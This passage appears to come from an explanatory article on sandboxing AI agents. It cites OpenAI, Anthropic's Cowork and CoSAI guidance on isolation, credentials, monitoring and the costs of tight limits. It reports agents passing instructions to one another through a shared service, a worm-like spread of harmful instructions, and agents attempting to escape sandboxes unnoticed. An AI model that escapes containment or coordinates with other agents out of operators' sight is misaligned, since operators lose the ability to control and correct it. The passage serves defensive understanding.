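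OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they could leave instructions for one another in a service they all used, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that personal agents which share email and documents could spread harmful instructions in the same way, like a computer worm. The clinic's agent and the hospital's agent, for example, could each be well sandboxed and still both read the shared schedule. Strengthening either sandbox wouldn't help, but a strict rule about what each agent may send would limit the damage.

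Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can repair flaws faster than new ones are found. A repaired flaw stays repaired, and defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, as OpenAI does. But today's models may miss flaws that next year's models will find. The engineers would have good evidence for their view if each round of testing found fewer ways out than the last, even as the attacking models improved. The October results are discouraging, although they come from one company and the first large campaign it has described.

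The engineers' case seems strongest where an operator can remove a connection. OpenAI can train a model without live internet access, so it doesn't need a filter that classifies every request correctly. The clinic can't cut its agent's connection, because the agent has to reach the messaging company.

CoSAI assumes that sandboxes will sometimes fail. It advises operators to patch every known exploitable flaw in the isolation, check before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should, and use short-lived credentials so that an escaped agent gains little. It also advises them to treat the connection to the model's provider as a possible way out of the sandbox. Anthropic learned the same lesson from Cowork.

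### What isolation costs

Cowork's virtual machine keeps out the security software that many companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Anthropic offers event logs, but they arrive after the fact, so nobody can use them to stop an agent during a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the logs aren't equivalent to live monitoring.

If a barrier blocks an agent's attempts to get out without alerting the operator, the operator may learn of them only when one succeeds. CoSAI therefore recommends an alert for every blocked connection, repeated rule violation or attempt to change the sandbox's settings, stored where the agent can't edit it. Anthropic discovered incidents in its own evaluations only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. The affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic concluded that live monitoring of the logs would have revealed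 the problem sooner.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. The temporary container in claude.ai is about the safest of Anthropic's designs, but Claude can do the least in it. Cowork can damage whatever is in the folder its user selects, but it would be little use without that folder. A model trained on a stored copy of the web gets no practice with pages that change while it is working, and it will encounter such pages as soon as customers use it. OpenAI also reports that its new controls took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost.

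Anthropic accepts more risk than it used to because the benefits have grown. It reported in May that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access had since become routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive.
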